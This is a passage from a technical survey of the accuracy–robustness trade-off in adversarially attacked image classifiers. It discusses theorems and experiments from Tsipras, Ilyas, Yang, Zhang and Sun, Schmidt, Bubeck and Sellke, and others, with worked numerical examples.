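Perhaps a cleverer classifier could combine the two kinds of feature and do well on both measures. Tsipras and colleagues proved that it could not. If a classifier's clean error is at most δ and the attacker's limit is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × δ.

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 1% clean error has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 4% clean error can reach at most 76%. A classifier that matches the 0.135% error of averaging the weak features is limited to 2.6%. At 5% clean error the bound is 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

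The proof depends on inputs where the strong feature indicates one label and the weak features come from the distribution of the other. About 500 of every 10,000 clean (unaltered) inputs are like this, all with a wrong strong feature, compared with about 9,500 of every 10,000 attacked inputs, all with a correct one. The two groups look the same, so no classifier can treat them differently. If a classifier follows the strong feature on a tenth of these inputs, it gets about 950 attacked inputs right and 50 clean inputs wrong, a ratio of 19 to 1. On the remaining inputs, where both kinds of feature indicate the same label, a classifier could gain robustness only by contradicting both, which would cause far more clean errors for each attacked input it got right.

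The theorem covers every possible classifier, including one designed with full knowledge of the distribution, so neither more data nor a different training method would remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness here. For a common type of linear classifier, with slightly more informative weak features (η of at least 0.04 when d = 10,000), Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy on clean data and under 1% under attack. Adversarial training puts all the weight on the strong feature and gives an accuracy of p both on clean data and under attack.

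The result depends on two conditions. The first is that the attacker can move the weak features far enough. If ε were 0.01, their average under attack would still lie two standard deviations on the correct side of zero. It would then be right 97.7% of the time, and would beat the strong feature with or without an attack. The second is that the strong feature is sometimes wrong. If p were 1, a classifier could use the strong feature alone and always be right, with or without an attack, even though the weak features would still predict the label and an attacker could still reverse them. Fragile features therefore create a conflict only if the robust features don't predict the label perfectly.

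### Fragile patterns in real images

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. On the training images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.1% and raised accuracy under attack from 13.7% to 76.1%. They also trained classifiers in the ordinary way on only the most strongly correlated pixels. When these classifiers used few pixels, they were more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding more weakly correlated pixels improved clean accuracy and reduced robustness, as the construction predicts.

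In deep networks the relevant patterns are harder to isolate than single pixels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, began with a definition that covers them. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, it is useful if

the average of y × f(x) is positive,

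and it is a non-robust feature if it is useful but

the average of [ the minimum over permitted δ of y × f(x + δ) ] is negative.

In the example above, the attack lowers this average from 0.03 to −0.03 for each weak feature, but only from 0.90 to 0.84 for the strong one.

A non-robust feature can also be highly predictive by itself if it varies on a small enough scale. Suppose a feature averages +0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Its sign almost always predicts the class correctly, but a change of 0.04 moves it from one class's average to the other's. Ilyas and colleagues analysed normally distributed classes and showed, for a slightly simplified version of the problem, that adversarial training amounts to treating features as noisier than they are. This reduces the influence of features that vary on a small scale the most, however useful they are.

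To test whether real images contain non-robust features, they tried to remove them. They first trained a robust network adversarially on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they then took another image at random and altered its pixels until the robust network's last hidden layer produced nearly the same values as for the original. The new image kept the original's label. Patterns that the robust network did not use still came from the random image, so they should no longer have predicted the label. The researchers also built a comparison dataset in the same way with an ordinary network. Finally, they trained new networks on both datasets without any adversarial examples and tested them on real images, with these results:

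| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 limit 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on the comparison dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.00% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset produced a good deal of robustness, though much less than adversarial training did. This suggests that networks' fragility comes at least partly from the training images, not only from the way they learn.

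The other experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify real images. Ilyas and colleagues picked a wrong class for each training image, made a small adversarial change that caused an ordinary network to assign the image to that class, and labelled the image as that class. A person would see, for example, a cat labelled "deer". They chose the wrong classes at random or by a fixed rule that replaced each class with the next one on the list. They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered images with the correct labels. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with its classes grouped into nine kinds of animal.

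| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result for the fixed rule is more striking because every visible pattern in those training images is paired with the wrong label. A network that learned from these patterns would label cats as deer and score close to zero. When the researchers used a robust network to make the adversarial changes instead, accuracy fell to 5.8%, and the new network gave the rule's wrong label for 65.5% of test images. Small changes that fool an ordinary network evidently contain information about real images of the target class.

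This would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since different networks can learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images relabelled by the fixed rule. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

### Objections to the experiments

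The online journal *Distill* published several responses. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the sceptics replicated and largely extended the findings. The criticisms are mostly about what the findings mean.

The relabelled images may contain faint traces of robust features, which a network could learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy obtained with randomly relabelled images. Such leakage is a much less plausible explanation for the result with the fixed rule, because any faint traces of the new class would have to outweigh a clearly visible object from the old one.

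Another objection is that some adversarial examples do not depend on useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool one network, do not transfer to others and teach a new network nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that models will stay vulnerable as long as they use non-robust features, whatever other weaknesses they have. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on this distinction and calls the examples that do not use such features "adversarial bugs". Fixing a bug need not reduce accuracy, so only the fragility that comes from useful features supports the argument from the data.

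*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are properties of images. It compared four ways of training networks, including self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. Robust features remained as useful as natural ones in all four. Non-robust features taken from ordinary classifiers became largely useless in the self-supervised networks, which suggests that they are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. A classifier that gave up those shortcuts might still lose accuracy, but a network trained differently might not need them.

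Even if we accept the experiments' results, they show only that accurate networks use non-robust features, while the argument requires that networks cannot be accurate without them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this difference and give a two-feature example in which ordinary training produces a fragile classifier, but adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Their experiments give good evidence that real images have weak features like those in the earlier construction, but do not show that p is below 1.

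### Distances between classes

If the classes are far enough apart, a perfect classifier must exist. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. An unaltered picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from the cats and more than r from any other class, so the classifier still picks cat. The classifier is therefore 100% accurate on both clean and attacked inputs.

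Yang and colleagues then measured the ℓ∞ distances in four image datasets. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes in the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Twice the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.200 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
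| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.010 |

The distances exceed 2ε in every case, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or about 27/255, more than three times the usual limit of 8/255. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They point out that the data used by Tsipras and colleagues are not separated, because normally distributed noise can produce any value under either label.

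That is true of the whole distribution, but a sample from it would look separated. With 10,000 noisy features, two inputs almost always differ by several units in at least one of them. In a sample of 50,000 inputs with the values used above, the closest pair with opposite labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, over thirty times 2ε. Those data would easily pass the distance test, but by the theorem no classifier can be both accurate and robust on them. Large distances between the images in a high-dimensional dataset are therefore weak evidence about the images that could occur. Yang and colleagues note that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution.

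Some direct evidence also suggests that the classes are not completely separated at 8/255. Some of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues examined had become clear pictures of something else. A few photographs therefore lie within 8/255 of a picture that people would put in another class, although such a picture might never occur naturally.

If the classes are separated, a robust and accurate classifier exists, but that doesn't mean anyone can train it. The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every image that could occur in each class, and researchers have only a finite set of examples. Using the distance to the nearest training image instead gives a different classifier, which the proof doesn't guarantee to be robust and accurate. In practice, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly,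 but only 44% of attacked test images. They blame current training methods. If they are right, the conflict comes from learning rather than from the data.

### Blurred classes and the Bayes error

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that the classes do overlap and that robustness makes the overlap worse. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a distribution:

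Bayes error = the average over x of [ 1 − the probability of the most likely class given x ].

The Bayes error is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one class, such as a photograph that could show either a cat or the back of a dog. Robustness requires a classifier to give the same answer for every point within ε of an example, so the example's label in effect applies to all of those points. Zhang and Sun represent this by spreading each example evenly over these points, which blurs the class distributions. They prove that blurring cannot lower the Bayes error and raises it wherever it creates new overlap between classes.

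A one-feature example shows why robust accuracy can have a ceiling. Suppose one class is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the other is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and an attacker can move any point by up to ε = 0.1. A classifier with its boundary at 1 has 100% clean accuracy. The attacker can push points within 0.1 of the boundary across it, and those points make up 10% of the data, so robust accuracy is 90%, the highest any boundary can achieve. If the first class instead ended at 0.9 and the second began at 1.1, the attacker could not push any point past 1, and robust accuracy would be 100%. The Bayes-error argument is therefore compatible with the theorem of Yang and colleagues. The dispute is over whether real classes have a gap between them.

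In the same example, the boundary at 1 is best for both ordinary and robust accuracy, so a ceiling on robust accuracy does not necessarily mean there is a trade-off. A trade-off arises if blurring changes which class is most likely at some inputs, because the best robust answer there differs from the best ordinary one. Zhang and Sun found this in Chan, an artificial dataset with two features, where blurring changed the most likely class near the centre and raised the Bayes error from 5.39% to 9.66%. In Moons, a dataset of two crescents, the error rose only from 8.54% to 9.24%.

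For CIFAR-10, they calculated that no classifier could have a certified accuracy above 67.49%. The best published result they cite, from 2023, was 62.84%. Both figures are for an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. The highest possible certified accuracy falls as the limit grows, especially steeply for CIFAR-10.

The ceiling also depends on an estimate of how the images in each class are distributed. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around each known image and adds the bumps together. Widening the bumps takes the classes from hardly overlapping to overlapping a great deal, and in 3,072 dimensions there are far too few images to determine the right width. The closest training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, while blurring by 2/255 extends each class by only 0.008, so blurring the images themselves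 would not produce any overlap. The overlap behind the 67.49% ceiling must therefore come from the bumps.

Zhang and Sun reply to the evidence of separation that photography and compression destroy information, so some uncertainty is inevitable. They cite CIFAR-10H, in which people relabelled CIFAR-10 images and disagreed on more than a third of them. But human disagreement is a poor measure of the limit for classifiers. Zhang and Sun estimate the ordinary Bayes error for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, at between 3.1% and 5.2%, yet the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model has an error rate of 0.5%. No classifier can beat the true Bayes error, so their estimate for CIFAR-10 is much too high.

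The formula for the ceiling also blurs the classes and then measures robustness on the blurred data, whereas robust accuracy concerns attacks on the original inputs. In the example where one class ends at 0.9 and the other begins at 1.1, the formula gives a ceiling of about 97%, but a classifier with its boundary at 1 achieves 100%. The result is therefore not a strict upper bound, even when the distribution is known exactly.

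The results of attacks on trained networks also make the ceiling hard to believe. At 8/255, MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, though less under an adapted attack, and the large transformer of Wu and colleagues scored 74.97%. These figures are upper estimates of true robust accuracy, so they cannot strictly refute a limit on it. But the transformer can be within the 67.49% ceiling at 2/255 only if more than 7% of the test images have an adversarial example within 2/255 that AutoAttack missed while searching up to 8/255.

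In a follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, Zhang and Sun (2024) relax the requirement by letting a small share of the points around an input receive a different answer. This raises the ceiling, and a larger permitted share raises it further. The weaker guarantee is useful against random disturbances, but a deliberate attacker needs to find only one of the points that receive a different answer.

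Bartoldson and colleagues judged 7.3% of CIFAR-10 test images invalid after attacks at 8/255, which suggests a much milder limit. If no classifier can be robust on those images, the ceiling on robust accuracy is about 93%, almost 18 points above the most robust known model.

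## The argument that the conflict comes from limited data, model size and training

An accurate and robust classifier may exist even though nobody has managed to train one. Researchers have proposed three obstacles: the training set is too small, the model is too simple, or the training method produces a fragile classifier when a robust one would fit the data equally well. More data, a more complex model or a better training method might overcome these obstacles, but none of them could remove a conflict between accuracy and robustness that is inherent in the data distribution.

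### How many examples robust learning needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a distribution simple enough for them to calculate how many examples a learner needs. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is a list of d features:

x = y × θ + noise

The learner does not know θ, a vector of d numbers with Euclidean length √d. The noise in each feature is independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. It can be large enough to hide the signal in any single feature, but σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), so the label can still be inferred from all the features together.

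In this setting, one training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. The score of a new input then averages about 10,000 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right about 99.99% of the time.

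Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 0.5. The learner's weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4. By changing all 10,000 features, the attacker can move the score by about 0.5 × 10,000 × 4 = 20,000, which makes almost every answer wrong. If the learner averages ten examples, much of the noise in the weights cancels. The attacker can then move the score by only about 7,500, and robust accuracy exceeds 99%.

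Schmidt and colleagues proved that, up to constant factors, ε²√d examples are enough for robust learning when ε is at most ¼, and that any learning algorithm needs at least ε²√d / log d. With fewer, its expected robust accuracy is about 50%, no better than guessing. This is because m examples give only a rough estimate of each entry of θ, typically of size √m/σ. If this is smaller than ε, the attacker can cancel the learned signal in every feature. When d grows sixteenfold and σ doubles, one example still gives high clean accuracy, but robust accuracy takes about four times as many examples.

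Experiments on real images fit this explanation. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that, like the network of Yang and colleagues, did far better on attacked training images than on attacked test images, where its accuracy was 47%. On SVHN, as the training set grew, clean accuracy stopped improving before robust accuracy did. The large gains that later researchers obtained from generated images also fit this explanation.

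However, the need for extra data depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed inputs whose features are all +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer value removes the attacker's changes, so one example is again enough. Linear classifiers, which cannot round, still need many more examples. Rounding works well on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but not on colour photographs.

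A more serious objection is that the theorem explains low robust accuracy but not the loss of clean accuracy. In the example above, the classifier based on ten examples is also more accurate on clean inputs than the one based on a single example.

### Correct examples that raise clean error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that training on correctly labelled altered examples can raise clean error. This can happen even when the true function is linear and free of noise, and the attacker's changes never alter the correct answer.

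In a small variation on their example, a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃, and the true parameters are θ = (1, 0, 1). The only training example is x = (0, 0, 1), with the correct answer 1. Infinitely many parameter settings fit it. Least-norm regression chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters, which is θ = (0, 0, 1).

The training data now also includes an altered version of the example, (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). Its correct answer is also 1, but the model predicts 0.9. To fit both examples, a model needs θ₃ = 1 and θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, and the least-norm solution is (½, ½, 1). An attacker can no longer change the model's predictions with this kind of alteration. But the new model gives weight to x₂, which the original model correctly ignored.

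The cost depends on how much each feature varies in real inputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, with average squares of 1 and 10. The average squared error on clean inputs is then

original model: 1 × (1 − 0)² + 10 × (0 − 0)² = 1

model trained on both: 1 × (1 − ½)² + 10 × (0 − ½)² = 2.75.

The extra example was correct, but it nearly tripled the clean error because least-norm regression treats all parameters alike, while clean error depends far more on θ₂ than on θ₁. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that such an example cannot raise the error if inputs vary equally in every direction, or if the training examples cover every direction. The problem therefore disappears with enough data.

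Unlabelled data can also remove the conflict. In robust self-training, which Yair Carmon and colleagues had used to improve robustness, an ordinary model first labels the unlabelled inputs. A second model then matches those labels as closely as possible, while fitting the original examples and giving the same answer to every altered version. In the example, the second model must still satisfy θ₃ = 1 and θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, but now minimises θ₁² + 10θ₂², its average squared disagreement with the ordinary model on real inputs. The solution is θ₁ = 10/11 and θ₂ = 1/11, which reduces the clean error to about 0.09.

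This works in general for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data. The true parameters satisfy all the constraints. Self-training moves the ordinary model to the nearest point that satisfies them, with distance measured by predictions on real inputs. This move can never take the model further from the true parameters, so its clean error is no higher than the ordinary model's. Its robust error equals its clean error.

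Raghunathan and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled photographs. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Self-training recovered more than half of the lost clean accuracy, but left it 4.6 points below that of an ordinary network trained with the same photographs. The linear theory therefore explains only part of the loss in deep networks. When the attacker could only rotate and shift images, robust training raised clean accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, so training on altered images doesn't always reduce clean accuracy.

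### Simple classifiers and robust ones

More data cannot help if the model cannot represent a robust classifier. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, assumed that robust classifiers exist because people seem to classify images robustly. He asked whether robust classifiers might have to be more complex than classifiers that are only accurate.

In his first construction, each feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and has the opposite sign otherwise. As with the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, the sum of enough features nearly always has the right sign, but an attacker who changes each feature by 0.5 can reverse the sign of nearly every sum. Here, however, rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before adding undoes the attack completely.

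Linear classifiers cannot round, and Nakkiran proved that their robust error stays above a fixed level, however many features there are. A linear classifier that adds up more of the features becomes more accurate on clean inputs but less robust. This trade-off disappears once the classifier can round, unlike the one in the data of Tsipras and colleagues.

Rounding adds little complexity, so Nakkiran gave another example in which robustness requires much more. The input contains a random string of bits, and the label is a function of those bits that no fast program can predict better than by guessing. Another feature also reveals the label, but its value differs between labels by only ε. An ordinary classifier can use that feature and always be right. An attacker can erase the difference, so a robust classifier has to compute the function from the bits, which takes exponential time.

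Nakkiran acknowledges that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature. His constructions prove that robustness can require complexity, but not that it does for photographs. Raghunathan and colleagues object that deep networks are expressive enough to fit even randomly labelled images. But a network that can memorise its training images may still be unable to represent a classifier that is robust on new ones.

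Networks often learn simpler functions than they could represent. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) trained three networks of different widths and depths on an artificial problem with two classes. All three learned decision boundaries too simple to be robust. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest training example was much more robust.

### The law of robustness

A more general result links robustness to the number of parameters. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that a small network can fit its training data only by being very sensitive to its input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version that includes deep networks. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of input features and p the number of parameters. Any model that fits the training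 data more closely than the noise in the labels should allow has a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

√(nd / p).

The full bound also has a factor for how far the training error falls below the noise level, and it leaves out logarithmic terms. Fitting n examples normally takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd.

The theorem has three assumptions:

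- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most inputs. Mixtures of such distributions are also allowed.
- The labels contain some noise, so that the input does not fully determine them.

The proof is a counting argument. If the labels are random, isoperimetry makes it hard for a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L to output +1 on many inputs and −1 on many others, so the probability that it fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. The chance that any of them fits is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the law. The law also applies to architectures with a small Lipschitz constant fixed by design, which cannot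 fit noisy labels if they have too few parameters.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸. The smallest network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained has 6 million parameters, so the bound on its Lipschitz constant is about 5. Their largest has 316 million, so the bound is about 0.7.

These figures should be read with caution because the law assumes inputs rescaled to a length of about 1. On that scale, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255, the usual limit, has a length of at most 0.03. If the labels are +1 and −1, a function with a Lipschitz constant of 30 could fit them and still resist such a change. The formula then gives a minimum of only about 170,000 parameters, so the law does not show that ordinary networks are too small to be robust at that limit.

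The right value of d is also uncertain. Images probably vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, and Bubeck and Sellke suggest using this smaller effective dimension. Assuming it is about a thousand, they estimate that robust ImageNet models need at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, compared with 10⁸ to 10⁹ in the robust models of the time, but they call this kind of comparison highly speculative. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension, which would lower the requirement to about 6 × 10⁸ parameters, within the range of those models.

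The factor d requires isoperimetry. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that isoperimetry is why a small Lipschitz constant limits a function's ability to match random labels. Without this assumption, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) obtains a bound of only √(n/p), so the number of parameters needed no longer has to grow with the dimension.

The law gives a necessary condition for smoothness and does not guarantee that a large network will be robust. It concerns training error and the largest sensitivity in the input space, not accuracy on attacked test images. It also applies only to models that fit the noise in their labels. This explains how small networks can benefit from 100 million generated images, even though nd is then about 3 × 10¹¹. Bartoldson and colleagues' networks generally saw each image once, so they had little opportunity to memorise it. Bubeck and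 Sellke point out that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a large model.

### Robust overfitting

Stopping early matters a great deal in adversarial training. When ordinary networks continue training after they fit the training set, their accuracy on test images usually improves or at least does not fall much. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training leads to what they called robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls while robust accuracy on training images continues to rise.

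On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8%, soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), and fell to 48.6% by the end. Clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period. A trade-off could explain these changes, but not those on ImageNet, where robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5% and clean accuracy fell from 63.0% to 49.5%.

Early stopping also changes how other methods compare. When Rice and colleagues stopped ordinary PGD training at its peak robustness, it matched the published robustness of TRADES, whose own result depended on stopping early. Self-training raised robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%, only 1.7 points above the 56.8% that early stopping achieves alone, but early stopping does not reproduce self-training's gain in clean accuracy.

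Wider networks were more robust both at their peak and at the end of training, but they also overfitted. Only one remedy that Rice and colleagues tried, combining unlabelled images with early stopping, clearly beat early stopping alone. It raised peak robustness on a smaller network from 53.3% to 59.8%. Limited data therefore seems to be an important cause of robust overfitting.

Some training images may do more harm than others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tracked the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images that were hardest for networks to learn. Robust accuracy on test images began to fall when the network started to fit attacked versions of these images, while its accuracy on the easiest 10,000 stayed the same. Leaving out hard images improved robustness, and it helped more than it did in ordinary training. Lee and colleagues conclude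 that the network memorises the labels of hard images without learning patterns that apply to other images.

Robust overfitting explains why a robust network may perform far worse than it could, but not why it loses clean accuracy. At its most robust, the CIFAR-10 network misclassified 13.9% of clean images, while ordinary networks of similar design misclassify about 5%.

### What gradient descent prefers

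When many parameter settings fit the training data, the training method determines which one the network ends up with, an effect called implicit bias. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proved that implicit bias can lead to fragile networks even when robust ones exist. The proof covered only attacks on the training examples. Frei, Vardi and colleagues extended the result to new examples in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023).

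They assumed that the data form k clusters, each with one label, and that the clusters' centres point in nearly perpendicular directions. The network has two layers and uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. For example, if there are 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, each tightly packed around a centre 100 units from the origin, any two centres are about 141 units apart.

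A robust network can give each cluster its own unit, which responds only to inputs near that cluster. An attacker has to move an input a distance of about 50 before the unit stops responding. A linear classifier can add up all 100 directions, giving each a plus or minus sign according to its label. It is just as accurate on clean inputs, but an attacker can bring its score to zero with a change of length 10 by pushing against all 100 directions at once.

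Frei and colleagues proved that gradient descent with very small steps, once its training loss is low enough, tends towards networks that share this weakness. These networks classify new examples accurately, but a change of order √(d/k) reverses nearly all their answers, while robust networks withstand changes of order √d. The result holds for networks of any width, so adding parameters does not help, even when the network reaches the size that the law of robustness requires. *Feature Averaging* (2024) similarly concludes that gradient descent produces a network about √k times less robust than one that gives each cluster its own unit.

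This bias of gradient descent depends on the activation function and the training objective. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) shows that replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version makes training favour robust networks on clustered data, and that shallow networks with the new unit are also much more robust on real datasets. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that when a linear classifier is trained on attacked examples, gradient descent tends towards the direction with the largest margin under attack.

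The results on clustered data explain why ordinary training produces fragile networks, but not why adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, because the robust network in this setting is also accurate.

### Where adversarial training itself loses accuracy

Two papers from October 2026 examine what adversarial training would achieve under ideal conditions. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, assume that the classifier can take any shape. They compare the boundary that gives the best robust accuracy with the boundary of the Bayes classifier, which always picks the more likely of two classes.

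With one feature, the Bayes boundary lies where the two classes are equally common. Under attack, a classifier misclassifies every input within ε of its boundary, so the best robust boundary lies where one class is as common at a distance ε to the right as the other is at a distance ε to the left. The two boundaries are ε/2 apart if one class thins out three times as steeply as the other thickens, and they coincide if the slopes match.

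Morris and colleagues proved that the shift is at most a constant times ε when the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε when it may have corners. They assume that one class becomes steadily more common than the other with distance from the boundary. Near a smooth boundary the two classes are almost equally likely, so the loss of clean accuracy should be smaller still, of order ε². An earlier bound on the shift was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), which is about 0.999 for d = 3,072 features and ε = 0.03, too large to be useful.

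This supports Nakkiran's explanation, because a sufficiently flexible classifier needs to give up only a little accuracy when ε is small. But the constant can grow in proportion to the number of features, so the theorem does not guarantee a small loss on images. A flexible model can also fail for lack of data, because the version of the theorem for finite datasets requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features. With only ten features, ε = 0.03 and a smooth boundary, that number is roughly 10³⁰.

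In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) studies a simplified language-model architecture that reads a few labelled examples and then classifies a new input without further training. After adversarial training on many tasks, a deep enough model approaches the best possible robust accuracy on new tasks of the same kind. But its clean accuracy can stay below that of an ordinarily trained model, even with infinitely many tasks and examples.

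The reason is that the best weights for clean accuracy and for robust accuracy differ. Suppose feature i has mean y × μᵢ and variance λᵢ, and the features are independent. The best weights are

for clean accuracy: μᵢ / λᵢ

for robust accuracy: μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ),

where τ grows with the size of the attack. Take one feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and another with mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. For an ℓ2 attack of size 0.54, τ is about 1, and the two classifiers perform as follows:

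| Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean accuracy (1 and 20) | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Best for robust accuracy (0.50 and 0.20) | 86.0% | 69.2% |

The classifier that is best on clean inputs relies on the low-variance feature, which is a non-robust feature of the kind Ilyas and colleagues described. More data, a larger model or better training would not remove this conflict, so the theorem supports the argument that the conflict lies in the data. When all variances are equal, as in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, the two sets of weights point in the same direction and the conflict disappears.

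Kumano also finds evidence that the conflict comes from limited data. The model needs one labelled example to come within a fixed distance of the best possible accuracy on clean inputs, and about √d examples to do so on attacked ones. In experiments with standard six-layer transformers on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%.

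The two papers' theorems are compatible. In Kumano's formula, τ approaches zero as the attack gets smaller, so the two classifiers converge, as the bound on the boundary's shift would suggest. At a fixed attack size, the unavoidable loss of accuracy depends on how the classes overlap, which nobody has measured reliably for photographs.

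## What intrinsic robustness means, and whether high dimensions rule it out

Researchers have also looked for a limit on robustness that follows from the geometry of the inputs alone, without having to measure how the classes overlap. They call this limit intrinsic robustness, but the term has three meanings in the literature:

- A model is intrinsically robust if it resists attacks after ordinary training, with no adversarial examples in its training data. Researchers can check this only by testing the finished model.
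- A model is intrinsically robust if its structure limits how strongly its output can respond to a change in the input, whatever it learns. A network with a small Lipschitz constant built into every layer is an example.
- The intrinsic robustness of a data distribution is the best robust accuracy that any classifier with at least a given error rate could reach on it.

The intrinsic robustness of a distribution matters for both kinds of model. If it were low for photographs, no design or training method could make a classifier robust unless its ordinary error were below the given rate.

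### A limit for imperfect classifiers

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, defined the limit formally. Let c(x) be the true class of an input x. For a classifier f and a random x,

risk = P[ f(x) ≠ c(x) ]

adversarial risk at ε = P[ f(x′) ≠ c(x′) for some x′ within ε of x ]

intrinsic robustness at ε = 1 − the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier with risk at least α.

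Adversarial risk compares the classifier's prediction at x′ with the true class of x′, while robust accuracy compares it with the label of the original x. The two definitions agree as long as no permitted change to x alters its true class.

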